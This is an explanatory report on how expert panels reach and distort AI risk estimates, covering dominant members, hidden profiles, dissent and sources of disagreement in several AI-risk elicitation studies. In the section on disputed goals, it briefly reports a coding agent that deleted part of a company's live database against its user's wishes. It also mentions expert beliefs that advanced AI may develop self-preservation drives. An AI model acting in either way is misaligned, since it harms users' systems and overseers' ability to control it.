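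The best-supported protection is to circulate reasons before any average. The evidence comes mainly from the 1996 experiment, in which people who read reasons without averages improved most. Rowe and Wright also cite some evidence from Best (1974) that reasons and averages together produce more accurate judgements than averages alone. However, reasons made little difference in the football study and produced no net gain in the 2023 experiment. The evidence is good enough to justify the small extra effort, but an organiser shouldn't assume that a well-informed dissenter will persuade the other members.

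Rowe and Wright recommend giving members the average along with the reasons, although their own experiment got its best result without the average. A facilitator could have members read the reasons and revise, then show them the median and let them revise again. The organiser could compare the two sets of revisions to see how much of the movement came after members saw the median.

The way a facilitator presents the reasons may also matter. When four members give the same argument, it can look four times as strong. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues suggest that a facilitator might combine similar arguments into one, so that the majority's case doesn't win by repetition. Their experiment did not test this, but combining arguments takes little effort and gives the dissenter's argument a fairer reading.

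Showing each member's confidence seems riskier. Bolger and Wright warn that confidence may signal status rather than expertise. A hesitant specialist could then lose influence to a confident generalist. The specialist might also be the first to change position, since low-confidence members changed most in the football study.

Madirolas and de Polavieja propose a more radical approach in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015). They use people's resistance to the group's answers to improve the collective estimate, hoping that those who hold firm know more. A fifth member who stayed at 60% would then count for more than one who gave way. But stubborn people also hold firm, and members who knew the rule could gain weight by refusing to move.

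The choice of members may help a minority as much as the choice of feedback does. Wright and Rowe review group forecasting in *Group-based judgmental forecasting* and conclude that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when the members are heterogeneous and the group protects minority opinion. This is a judgement about the literature as a whole, so it is weaker evidence than a trial comparing protected and unprotected minorities would be.

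The most useful experiment for AI panels would give one member better evidence than the others and then vary the feedback. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues' method would suit this well, because each participant responds to answers that the researchers have prepared in advance. They estimate that comparing panels of five and nine members would require 840 people in real groups, but only about 120 with prepared answers, plus up to 60 to supply those answers. Researchers could give each participant a relevant fact that most of the prepared answers had missed, then show some participants only the median, some only the reasons, and some both. They could then count how many participants abandoned a correct answer.

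## How dominant members, chairs and facilitators shape the result

Panel members sometimes follow one person rather than the majority. A dominant member is one whose view affects the result more than other members' views do, for reasons such as rank, confidence or speaking time. Chairs and facilitators can have as much influence without giving an estimate, because they run the discussion and write the questions and summaries. A dominant member can make a minority estimate disappear quickly by siding with the majority, but can also lead the panel to adopt a minority estimate that nobody else started near.

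### What anonymity removes

Anonymity works best at limiting the influence of rank. Members can't defer to the head of a large laboratory if they don't know which estimate is hers, although a rationale that mentions "our unreleased model" may identify her. Confidence is harder to hide than rank. Gürçay and colleagues repeat Bolger and Wright's warning that confidence ratings can hint at members' identities in an anonymous panel, and a firmly worded rationale can do the same. Anonymity also doesn't stop one member from writing most of the comments.

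Speaking first is a separate advantage. Sadler's *Social Learning* describes the classic model of herding, in which people choose between two options in turn, each with a private clue and a view of the earlier choices. Suppose each clue is right 60% of the time, and people whose evidence is evenly balanced follow their own clue. If the first two people make the same choice, the third should copy them even if the third clue points the other way, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the later clues have no effect. However many people take part, the group settles on the right option about 69% of the time, whereas the majority of 101 people voting without seeing one another's choices would be right about 98% of the time.

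Names have no effect in this model, so hiding them wouldn't help. Delphi and IDEA avoid the problem by collecting everyone's first answer before showing any of them. An anonymous online form that displayed each answer as it arrived would still have the problem.

Being the first to explain a subject may also give a panel member more influence. In the model in *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (Banerjee, Breza and colleagues, 2019), a person's influence is roughly proportional to the number of uninformed people who first hear about the matter through them. On an unfamiliar AI risk, the member who briefs the others could therefore strongly influence their estimates before anyone offers another view.

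Anonymity doesn't limit the facilitator's control over the questions, summaries and drafts. It may even increase the facilitator's power, because members who don't know who the others are can't confer privately.

### DeGroot's model of repeated averaging

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model of how experts might reach agreement. As *On Reaching a Consensus Using Degroot's Iterative Pooling* explains, experts who learn one another's opinions and respect one another's skills will probably revise their own, and they can repeat this indefinitely. In the simplest version, each member takes a weighted average of everyone's current views, including their own. If wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j, and each member's weights add up to 1, member i's new view is

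xᵢ′ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

In a hypothetical panel of three, the dominant member puts a weight of 0.8 on their own view and 0.1 on each colleague's. Each colleague puts 0.5 on the dominant member's view, 0.4 on their own and 0.1 on the other colleague's. The dominant member and one colleague start with estimates of 5%, and the other colleague starts at 50%.

After one round, the dominant member's estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%. The colleague who started at 5% is also at 9.5%, and the dissenter has fallen from 50% to 23%. Two rounds later, all three estimates are between 11% and 13%, and they eventually settle at about 11%.

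The final figure is a weighted average of the first estimates, and the weights measure each member's long-run influence. If the dominant member's influence is π, then

π = 0.8π + 0.5(1 − π)

because the dominant member keeps 0.8 of their own weight and receives 0.5 of everyone else's. This gives π = 5/7, or 71%, and leaves each colleague with 14%.

If the dominant member starts at 50% and both colleagues start at 5%, the panel settles at about 37%. The plain mean of the first estimates is 20% whichever member is dominant. A dominant member can therefore suppress a minority view or impose it on the rest of the panel.

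The gap between the highest and lowest estimates shrinks equally fast in both cases, from 45 percentage points to 13.5, then 4, then 1.2. A facilitator who watched only this gap could not tell whether the panel was heading for 11% or 37%. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, similarly conclude that, in large groups, how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they arrive at the truth. They prove that everyone in a large group converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential member approaches zero as the group grows.

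A panel of three is far too small for that theorem to apply, but one person's influence also matters there because averaging cancels errors only if no single error has too much weight. If the members' errors are independent and each has variance σ², the plain mean of the three estimates has an error variance of 0.33σ². With the influence shares above, the error variance is 0.55σ², which is higher than the 0.5σ² from a plain mean of only two independent estimates.

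A dominant member's extra weight makes the panel's estimate less accurate only if that member is no better informed than the rest. The shares of 71%, 14% and 14% would be the best weights if the dominant member's error variance were a fifth of each colleague's. But a panel would need test questions to know whether one of its members was that much more accurate.

A member dominates this panel by giving colleagues little weight and receiving a lot of weight from them. If the dominant member keeps a weight of s on their own view and each colleague gives them d, their influence is d/(d + 1 − s). With s at 0.8 and d at 0.5, that influence is 71%, and reducing either d to 0.2 or s to 0.5 lowers it to 50%. Anonymity can make colleagues defer less, but it can't make a stubborn member give more weight to their views. In the model, a member who never moves eventually brings everyone to their own figure,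 even if the others give them very little weight, which is another reason to stop after two or three rounds.

The model keeps members' weights fixed, but real people may trust a colleague less after hearing a bad argument, or change their minds because of new evidence. The model therefore best describes a panel whose members exchange numbers and little else.

### Facts that only one member knows

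A panel can also fail to adopt a well-founded view when no one dominates, if each member knows only part of the evidence for it. Researchers call this a hidden profile. The members together have enough information to find the best answer, but none of them has enough alone.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose A.

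In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of its good ones. Each student got a different two, so the group together still had all eight. The students had also been warned that others might know things they didn't. Only 18% of these groups chose A. In the version in which B looked best to everyone, support for B grew from 61% of the students before discussion to 75% after.

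Stasser and Titus explain this partly by how many people can bring up a fact. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning something they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already favour. After the discussion, students in the groups with divided information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand.

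Lone dissenters did especially poorly. Across all conditions, 25 groups began with three members supporting one candidate and one supporting another, and none of them chose the lone member's candidate. All seven groups that chose A when information was divided among members happened to start with at least two of A's supporters. In the hypothetical panel, the fifth member has nobody to support their point about the accident report.

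Talking more about facts that everyone in a group already knows doesn't seem to improve the group's decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

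### Real dissenters and appointed ones

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to make groups exchange more information. Their experiment didn't show this, but a later one by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) did. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, they gave groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates and divided the information so that the best candidate was hard to identify.

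When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, 7% of the groups chose the best one. The share was 26% when members disagreed but none was right, and 62% when they disagreed and one was right. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, against 15 for the others, and mentioned more of the information.

The 26% suggests that even a wrong dissenter can help the others find the right answer, which is encouraging for panels that want to keep their dissenters. However, these groups had to choose one candidate, while a group estimating a probability can avoid the argument by settling on a number in between.

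If nobody disagrees, an organiser might appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preferred answer. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. In *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018), Nemeth describes that experiment and an earlier one.

In the earlier experiment, participants discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. They all favoured a low sum. The researchers had written the other members' messages in advance, and in some groups one of these members argued for a high sum. The arguments were the same whether that member was sincere or playing devil's advocate. Participants who faced a sincere dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their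 own position.

In the 2001 experiment, an accomplice typed the same scripted objections into an eight-round discussion of a management problem. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the script, or one known to believe it. Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only the sincere dissenter led them to produce more solutions and more creative ones. Even the devil's advocate known to believe the script made no significant difference.

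Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing the role of dissenter because they can't change that person's mind. But both experiments measured thoughts and ideas, so they don't show that a sincere dissenter makes a panel's estimates more accurate.

The evidence against devil's advocates is also mixed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews in which such techniques improved group decisions, perhaps because they structured the discussion. In an experiment with 201 employees and managers, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found that real disagreement was better than a devil's advocate at keeping groups from looking mainly for information that confirmed their view. A panel with no dissenters may still gain from appointing a devil's advocate, but a panel that already has a dissenter, such as a fifth member at 60%, would do better to keep and hear that person.

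### Ninety seconds of chat

Gürçay and colleagues found evidence more favourable to discussion. Students at the University of Pennsylvania estimated 16 quantities, such as the share of Americans without medical insurance and the height of the tallest building. Some then discussed each question for 90 seconds in an online chat, in groups of eight to ten, where they could see everyone's first estimate and confidence rating. Others answered again on their own.

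The students who chatted gave significantly more accurate second estimates on 12 of the 16 questions. Those who answered alone didn't significantly improve on any, so thinking again can't explain the gain. The most accurate student in each group generally changed their estimate less than the others did, and the least accurate changed theirs more on every question, much as the theory of errors predicts.

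Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich data and found that social influence had improved accuracy there too. But most of their tests, in both experiments, compared the errors of individual students, which tend to fall whenever people converge. Their results are therefore better evidence that discussion improves individual estimates than that it improves a panel's published figure.

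They describe the revisions with a simple formula. If a student in a group of n expects to do better than c of the others, the new estimate is

(c/n) × own first estimate + (1 − c/n) × group median

Under this rule, the fifth member of the hypothetical panel would lower their estimate from 60% to 48.6% if they expected to do better than all four colleagues, and to 14.4% if they expected to do better than only one. How far the minority estimate fell would therefore depend on the member's self-confidence, which may have little to do with the evidence.

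On all 16 questions, the group's second estimate was less accurate than the best first estimate in the group. This comparison is harsh because the students couldn't have known in advance whose estimate would be best. But the result suggests that the groups failed to use some of what their members knew, possibly because the students were strangers and didn't know who was an expert on what.

The experiment also removed many of the usual sources of dominance. The students gave their first answers before the chat, typed from separate cubicles and had little time for long arguments. The experiment is good evidence for short, structured discussions, but it provides little evidence about how a committee of senior researchers would behave in a two-day meeting.

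### Two groups and the same evidence

An AI risk study shows how much the result can depend on which experts talk to each other. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a SaferAI pilot that preceded the larger ransomware study. Experts estimated the chance that a cybercrime group would succeed in creating malware with the help of a language model. The organisers indicated how capable the model was by describing the hardest hacking task it could solve. They used five tasks from the Cybench benchmark, and the fastest human team took 7 minutes on the easiest and 330 minutes on the hardest.

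The organisers invited 20 experts, and seven completed the two-hour online workshop. They split the participants into two groups, separating people from the same organisation. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, five minutes for a moderated discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise. For the fourth task, Murray and colleagues later removed the answers of two experts who had misread the question, which left three experts in Group A and two in Group B.

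| Fourth task | First estimates | Mean | Revised estimates | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 51.7% | 60%, 55%, 60% | 58.3% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33.5% | 33%, 33% | 33.0% |

Each group narrowed, but the gap between their means grew from 18 to 25 percentage points.

The groups had interpreted the same evidence in opposite ways. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve such hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that benchmark tasks are isolated puzzles while real malware development is messy, and that few people know how to use a language model well for it. Both arguments have some merit, and the workshop produced no evidence that could show which was right.

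The groups' revised means differed by less than 3 points on the first task but by 34 on the fifth. Some of this growth is natural, since people have more room to disagree about what harder tasks show. But by the fourth task, each group had discussed three others, so even the first estimates were no longer independent. On the fifth task, one member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on whether a task was hard and more on whether it resembled a real network.

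The Group A member who started at 40% on the fourth task was closer to both members of Group B than to either colleague in Group A, and moved up to 55% after the discussion. In Group B, 40% would have been the highest estimate, and the same person might well have moved down. The organisers' choice of groups may therefore have affected the result as much as the experts' knowledge did.

Five people are too few for any of this to be firm evidence. The two groups may have differed by chance from the start, and Murray and colleagues don't report who spoke first or longest, so it's unclear whether either group had a dominant member. The plain mean of all five revised estimates, 48%, falls between the two groups.

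### What the facilitator controls

The organisers of the pilot also influenced the estimates in other ways, several of which they report. They told the experts that criminals without a language model would succeed 25% of the time, an estimate by professional forecasters in another study. All but one of the experts' first estimates on the easiest task were between 25% and 35%. These estimates may have been sensible for an easy task, but the supplied figure probably also kept them close to 25%.

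The organisers presented the tasks in order of difficulty, and some experts felt pressure to raise their estimate each time. The wording also left it unclear whether the model could solve a task consistently or only once. Any organiser has to make choices like these, and none of them required bad faith. An organiser could test how much they matter by giving the tasks to different members in different orders, or by telling only half of them the starting figure.

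Recruiting more experts doesn't reduce this kind of influence. If every member moves a fifth of the way towards a figure that the facilitator emphasises in the summary, the panel's mean also moves a fifth of the way, whether there are five members or 500. The facilitator can check the summary with little effort by asking dissenters whether it presents their reasons fairly before sending it to everyone, or by having a second person write one independently and comparing the two.

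In a meeting, the chair decides who speaks, in what order and for how long, and may later draft the report. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that groups often bargain over their initial preferences before they have discussed the facts. In one of their groups, the members found that they agreed and chose their candidate without mentioning any facts. A chair can reduce this risk by collecting first estimates privately, then asking each member for a fact the others may not know before revealing any numbers. It also helps if the chair gives their own opinion last or not at all.

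An organiser with enough experts can also run two or more separate groups, as SaferAI did. On the fourth task, Group A gave three estimates between 55% and 60%, while Group B gave two identical estimates of 33%, so either group alone would have looked like a consensus. If the groups disagree, the organiser can show each group the other's reasons and ask for final private estimates, while keeping the earlier figures for the report.

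## What AI experts disagree about: definitions, evidence or models

SaferAI's two groups of experts disagreed about what benchmark results mean, so more time or more results would probably not have brought them to agreement. Other disagreements on AI panels have simpler causes, and some cannot be resolved by any evidence. An organiser who knows why the members disagree can decide whether to reword the question, circulate a document, pay for a test or leave the matter to the decision-maker.

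### Four kinds of disagreement and how to test for them

Panel members may read the question differently. To check, the facilitator can ask each member to describe the event or system they had in mind, then fix one meaning and ask again. If the estimates converge without any new information about the subject, the wording caused the disagreement, as it did with Lorenz and Fritz's question about ransom payments.

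Panel members may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. For example, one member may have read an accident report that the others haven't. A panel can test for this by giving everyone the same file and asking for new estimates in private. The test is imperfect because someone who has spent ten years investigating accidents knows more than a file can include. But if the gap between estimates stays just as wide after everyone has read the same material, different evidence is probably not the main cause.

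Some members read the same evidence through different models of how AI develops. Bayes' rule shows how this works. When a new result comes in, a member's odds that a harmful event will happen should change like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the event is coming ÷ chance of the result if it isn't)

Suppose two members both put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, which is odds of 0.25. A company then releases an AI agent that can work alone for a month. One member thinks such an agent is four times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in a world that isn't, so their odds rise to 1 and their estimate to 50%. The other member thinks the agent is equally likely in both worlds and stays at 20%. They now disagree, although they started with the same estimate and saw the same news. A facilitator can test whether members interpret evidence differently by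 describing a result that nobody has seen yet and asking each member how it would change their estimate.

Finally, members' values may differ. The facilitator can ask whether they would still recommend different things if they agreed on all the facts and probabilities. Values shouldn't affect the probability members give to a clearly defined event, but they can affect how members define it, for instance when they decide whether the collapse of one country's democracy counts as a catastrophe.

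It makes sense to check the wording first, because the other tests are of little use if the panel members are answering different questions. In practice, most disagreements come from more than one source, such as different definitions combined with different evidence or models.

### Fifteen computer scientists and a numeracy test

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a Survey of Adult Skills that tests how well adults read and handle numbers. In 2021, the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer the test questions, and it published the results in 2023 in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?*

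For each question, the experts chose a rating from 0% (AI can't do it) to 100% (AI can do it), with 50% meaning "maybe". They were asked to assume that developers had up to a year and a million dollars to adapt existing technology to the test. They agreed fairly well on the literacy questions. At least two thirds of those who gave a definite answer were on the same side for 48 of the 57 questions.

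Experts struggled to agree on how well AI could answer the OECD's numeracy questions, so the OECD added four specialists in mathematical reasoning by AI, bringing the panel to 15. Five of the 15 gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%. The panel reached a two-thirds majority on only 18 of the 56 questions.

The experts were less hesitant about numeracy than about literacy, answering "maybe" or "don't know" in 12% of numeracy ratings and 20% of literacy ratings. If they had disagreed about numeracy because the evidence was thin, we would expect more of these answers. Confident ratings at opposite ends of the scale suggest that the experts may have interpreted the questions differently.

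The discussion among the original 11 experts showed that they had different ideas of the system they were rating on the numeracy test, which mixes tables, maps, graphs and pictures. Some treated each question as a separate problem and asked whether developers could train a system to solve it. Others imagined a single system that could reason about numbers in any of these formats, and gave lower ratings. The instructions had asked for one system per test.

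One disputed question is how much a salesperson should be reimbursed for her last trip, given her travel log. The answer takes one multiplication and one addition. The optimists argued that developers could train a question-answering system on enough similar tables. The pessimists accepted that this might work for the travel log but doubted that anyone could build one system for the log and all the other questions, so both groups could have been right.

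The OECD then rewrote the exercise. It gave the four specialists a description of the test and nine sample questions, and they had to describe a system that could take the whole test. The new instructions also replaced the million-dollar budget with that of a major commercial AI project. The four still disagreed. One gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones and the other two were in the middle.

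Clearer instructions didn't bring the specialists' ratings together, but their discussion suggested that the wording was still part of the problem. All four found the exercise clear and thought that AI was close to passing the test. The three with middle or high ratings reasoned that a development project would succeed within a year. The one with the lowest ratings had judged the technology as it stood that day, but agreed that AI would probably get there within a year. The new instructions had clarified what kind of system to rate but not the date at which to rate it. The evidence is limited because there were only four specialists, and the field had also advanced by the time they gave their ratings in 2022.

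The OECD scored AI by simple majority. It counted ratings of 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, and left out the maybes. It counted AI as able to answer a question if more than half of the remaining experts said yes. By this method, AI could answer 67% of the easiest numeracy questions, 75% and 63% of those at the next two levels, and 40% of the hardest.

Under a majority rule, one expert can greatly change the result when the panel is evenly split. If eight of 15 experts said yes to every question, AI would score 100%, but if one of those eight switched to no on every question, it would score 0%. In the actual panel, the five most pessimistic and four most optimistic experts largely cancelled each other out, so much of the result depended on the six in between. The OECD warned that the numeracy scores were based on weak agreement among the experts.

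According to the abstract, AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and 57% to 88% in numeracy. The numeracy range is better than a single number, but it doesn't show that a third of the experts thought AI could answer few or none of the numeracy questions. Asking every expert for two ratings, one for a system built for this test and one for a general system, would have been more useful, and the panel might well have agreed on both.

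### Where 272 experts agreed

A 2025 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues shows all four kinds of disagreement. Its experts rated the vulnerability of seven groups, such as AI developers, users and regulators, to each of 24 risks. The panel met the consensus rule in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of those where it was "moderately vulnerable".

Part of this difference may come from the scale. Ratings stop at 5, so experts who think a group is badly exposed and experts who think it is desperately exposed give it the same rating. In the middle of the scale, experts can differ in both directions, so it is harder for most of them to choose the same number. But the requirement that 90% of ratings lie within one point of the median is stricter at the top, where only 4 and 5 qualify. So the experts probably did agree more about the extreme cases,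 though by less than the gap between 81% and 14% suggests.

The consensus rule is slightly uncertain. In their methods section, Saeri and colleagues require more than 60% of ratings to fall exactly on the median, but in the supplement they give the figure as 50%.

They consider disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to what, and disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values. The experts' anonymous comments support this. One expert compared AI with knives and argued that users should answer for discriminatory results, because holding manufacturers responsible for knife crime would only lead them to make blunt knives. Another compared AI with social media, arguing that although individuals share false stories, the platforms are the best place to intervene.

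More data about AI won't show which comparison is fairer, but even this dispute has a factual part. The expert who wrote about knives also claimed that nobody can trace a particular case of discrimination to a particular choice of training data, and researchers could test that claim.

### The same words, different risks

Other comments show that experts read the questions differently. One expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. If it overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, they are less likely to get transplants, and some will die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that those patients' insurance wouldn't cover. So the formula could have caused many deaths or none, depending on what it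 is compared with.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for every estimate twice, once for business as usual and once for a world with "pragmatic" measures against AI risks. They kept the description of those measures short because they thought specific figures would steer the answers, and they acknowledged that experts may have imagined different policies. The mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% in the second scenario, but that drop can't be tied to any single set of policies.

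The definition of a catastrophe was also broad, covering more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable damage to things like privacy and democracy. An expert thinking of a financial crash and another thinking of an engineered pandemic could give very different probabilities without disagreeing about how likely either event is.

The comments on AI systems that pursue their own goals are harder to sort, but two of the experts have different models of how AI develops. One extended the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish and expected systems able to do 40 to 80 hours of an engineer's work by 2030. This expert thought a catastrophe quite likely if nothing changed. The other expected many narrow systems, each pursuing something like profit or user engagement, rather than one superintelligence, and so put more weight on medium-sized harms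 and less on extreme ones.

A third dispute looked similar but was at least partly about the word "goal". Some experts argued that AI has no real goals. Another cited a coding agent that deleted part of a company's live database while working through its own list of subtasks, and said the agent had pursued a goal against its user's wishes. A facilitator could ask both sides how often such deletions will happen and how bad they will get. If their forecasts match, they disagree only about what counts as a goal.

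### The spread behind a mean of 21.5%

The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Each divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Most of their averages were close to "substantial", the middle of the scale, but the experts differed sharply in how many points they put on "catastrophic".

Very different answers can have the same average. An expert who puts 50 points on negligible harm and 50 on catastrophic harm has an expected severity of 3 out of 5, and so does one who puts all 100 points on substantial harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an online chart of the third-round results, plots each risk as a single dot by its expected severity and its chance of at least substantial harm, so it doesn't show how much the experts disagreed.

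The interval from 16.9% to 26.4% describes only the uncertainty of the mean, but a reader can use it to estimate the spread. A 95% interval is usually about 3.92 standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the estimates (s) divided by the square root of the number of experts (n). So

s ≈ √n × (upper end − lower end) ÷ 3.92

In the study, 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them answered, the standard deviation of their answers was about 27 percentage points. The table gives the same rough calculation for the five risks the panel rated most severe.

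| Risk | Experts | Mean chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the mean | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

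For all five risks, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since no estimate can be below zero, some experts must have given estimates more than twice the mean. For dangerous capabilities, the mean is 21.5%, so some experts said more than 43%, and most of the others must have been well below that. A hypothetical panel in which three quarters of the experts said 6% and one quarter said 67% would match the mean and standard deviation. Many other patterns would also fit, but none in which every expert is close to 21.5%.

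In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, says it is worrying that "experts are seeing a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes" in so many areas. The mean was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, but that doesn't show that most experts gave estimates of at least 10%. In the invented pattern, the mean is over 20% while three quarters of the experts are below 10%.

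MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the study's online charts, wrongly describes the bars for each risk as showing "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". Each bar shows the average number of points that experts gave to that outcome, and nobody had to choose one. The guide's wording could lead a reader to conclude that about a fifth of the experts expect a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities.

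It is also unclear how much the experts changed their ratings over the three rounds. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, but neither the paper nor the supplement compares the first round with the last. The comments show that some experts changed their minds. One raised their scores for competition between AI developers after other experts had traced severe harms to it. Others wrote that they had read the comments and were keeping their ratings. A short table of first-round and final standard deviations would show which reaction was more common.

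### AI as a tool or as an agent

Public estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from practically zero (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99% (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and researchers to find out why such estimates differ.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first tended to think that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, that we could simply turn off a misbehaving system, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the second expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. These are different models of AI, and they affect how people interpret almost any new result. For example, the first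 group would see a more capable agent as a better tool, while the second would see it as harder to control.

Field suspects that experts' disagreement often comes from a lack of knowledge rather than a real difference of opinion. The survey asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among experts familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

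This doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried, because people who are already worried are more likely to read the literature in which the concepts appear. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from one fellowship programme, where they would have met both the concepts and other worried people. The link is also weak in places. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

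Field also ran a small experiment that comes close to testing whether different evidence explains the disagreement. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Their views hardly changed, and the effect of the warnings wasn't clearly different from that of the article.

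If missing information were the main cause, the warnings should have had more effect. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text. An experiment that small could have missed a small or moderate effect. It is weak evidence that the two groups have different models, and it gives little indication of what a month of reading would do.

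Some of the answers also suggest a problem with the wording of the questions. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two statements are consistent, but a reader who saw only one of the answers would misjudge those experts' views.

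Values and factual beliefs were also correlated. Field asked when humanity should build AI that does science better than the best human scientists. On a five-point scale, people who answered "never" rated the claim that we can always turn AI off at 1.8 on average, while those who answered "soon" rated it at 3.4. People may oppose building such systems because they doubt we could turn them off, or the opposition may come first and cause the doubt. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but a panel could ask each member what they would recommend if the off switch were certain to work.

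The 111 participants volunteered after Field emailed about 1,090 people. At most about ten of the participants were safety researchers. The two clusters are therefore better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how many experts hold them.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their Delphi study could not. In this method, people with opposing views work together to find the specific points on which their disagreement depends. It seems well suited to people with different models, though it may not always produce agreement. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Rosenberg and others on AI-risk debates whose title refers to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

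### Two camps at 1% and 40%

Suppose a panel splits into two equal camps, one putting the chance of a harmful event next year at 1% and the other at 40%. The mean is 20.5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 7.6%, but nobody on the panel believes either figure.

The facilitator should first check whether both camps mean the same event. If they don't, the panel should publish a separate figure for each.

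If they do mean the same event, the average can still be useful. Suppose the event would cost 100 million dollars, and a regulator can prevent it by spending 10 million. The spending is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. The camps disagree about whether it is, and the regulator has to decide today. If w is the chance that the 40% camp is right, the probability to use is

p = 0.01(1 − w) + 0.40w

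If w is one half, this gives 20.5%, so the regulator should spend the money. As Keith's argument implies, the camps can be equal in size without being equally likely to be right. But the regulator doesn't need to know w exactly, because any value above about 23% leads to the same decision.

Relying on the average becomes a problem when the regulator could find out more before deciding. Acting at once costs 10 million dollars. If an investigation could show which camp was right, the regulator would spend the 10 million only if the 40% camp was right. Otherwise it would accept a 1% chance of losing 100 million, an expected loss of 1 million. If each camp is equally likely to be right, the expected cost after investigating is 5.5 million, so the investigation is worth up to 4.5 million dollars. If every member had said 20.5%, the average would have been the same, but there would have been no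 dispute between camps to investigate.

The investigation is worth nothing if prevention costs less than $1 million or more than $40 million, because the camps then agree on what to do. It also can't help if the camps agree on the facts but differ in their values. The regulator then has to choose between those values, and averaging the experts' recommendations would hide that choice.

The average is even less informative about a longer period. Suppose each camp applies its figure independently to each of the next ten years. A reader who takes 20.5% as the yearly risk will put the chance of ten years without the event at about 10%. That chance is 90% if the 1% camp is right and less than 1% if the 40% camp is right. If the camps are equally likely to be right, it is about 46%.

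Knowing each camp's estimate also lets a reader revise the forecast as events unfold. If the event happens in the first year, the 40% camp is almost certainly right, and the estimate for the following year should rise to 39%. After five years without the event, the estimate should fall to about 4%. A reader who knew only the average could not work out either figure.

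## How often minority forecasts of AI progress were right

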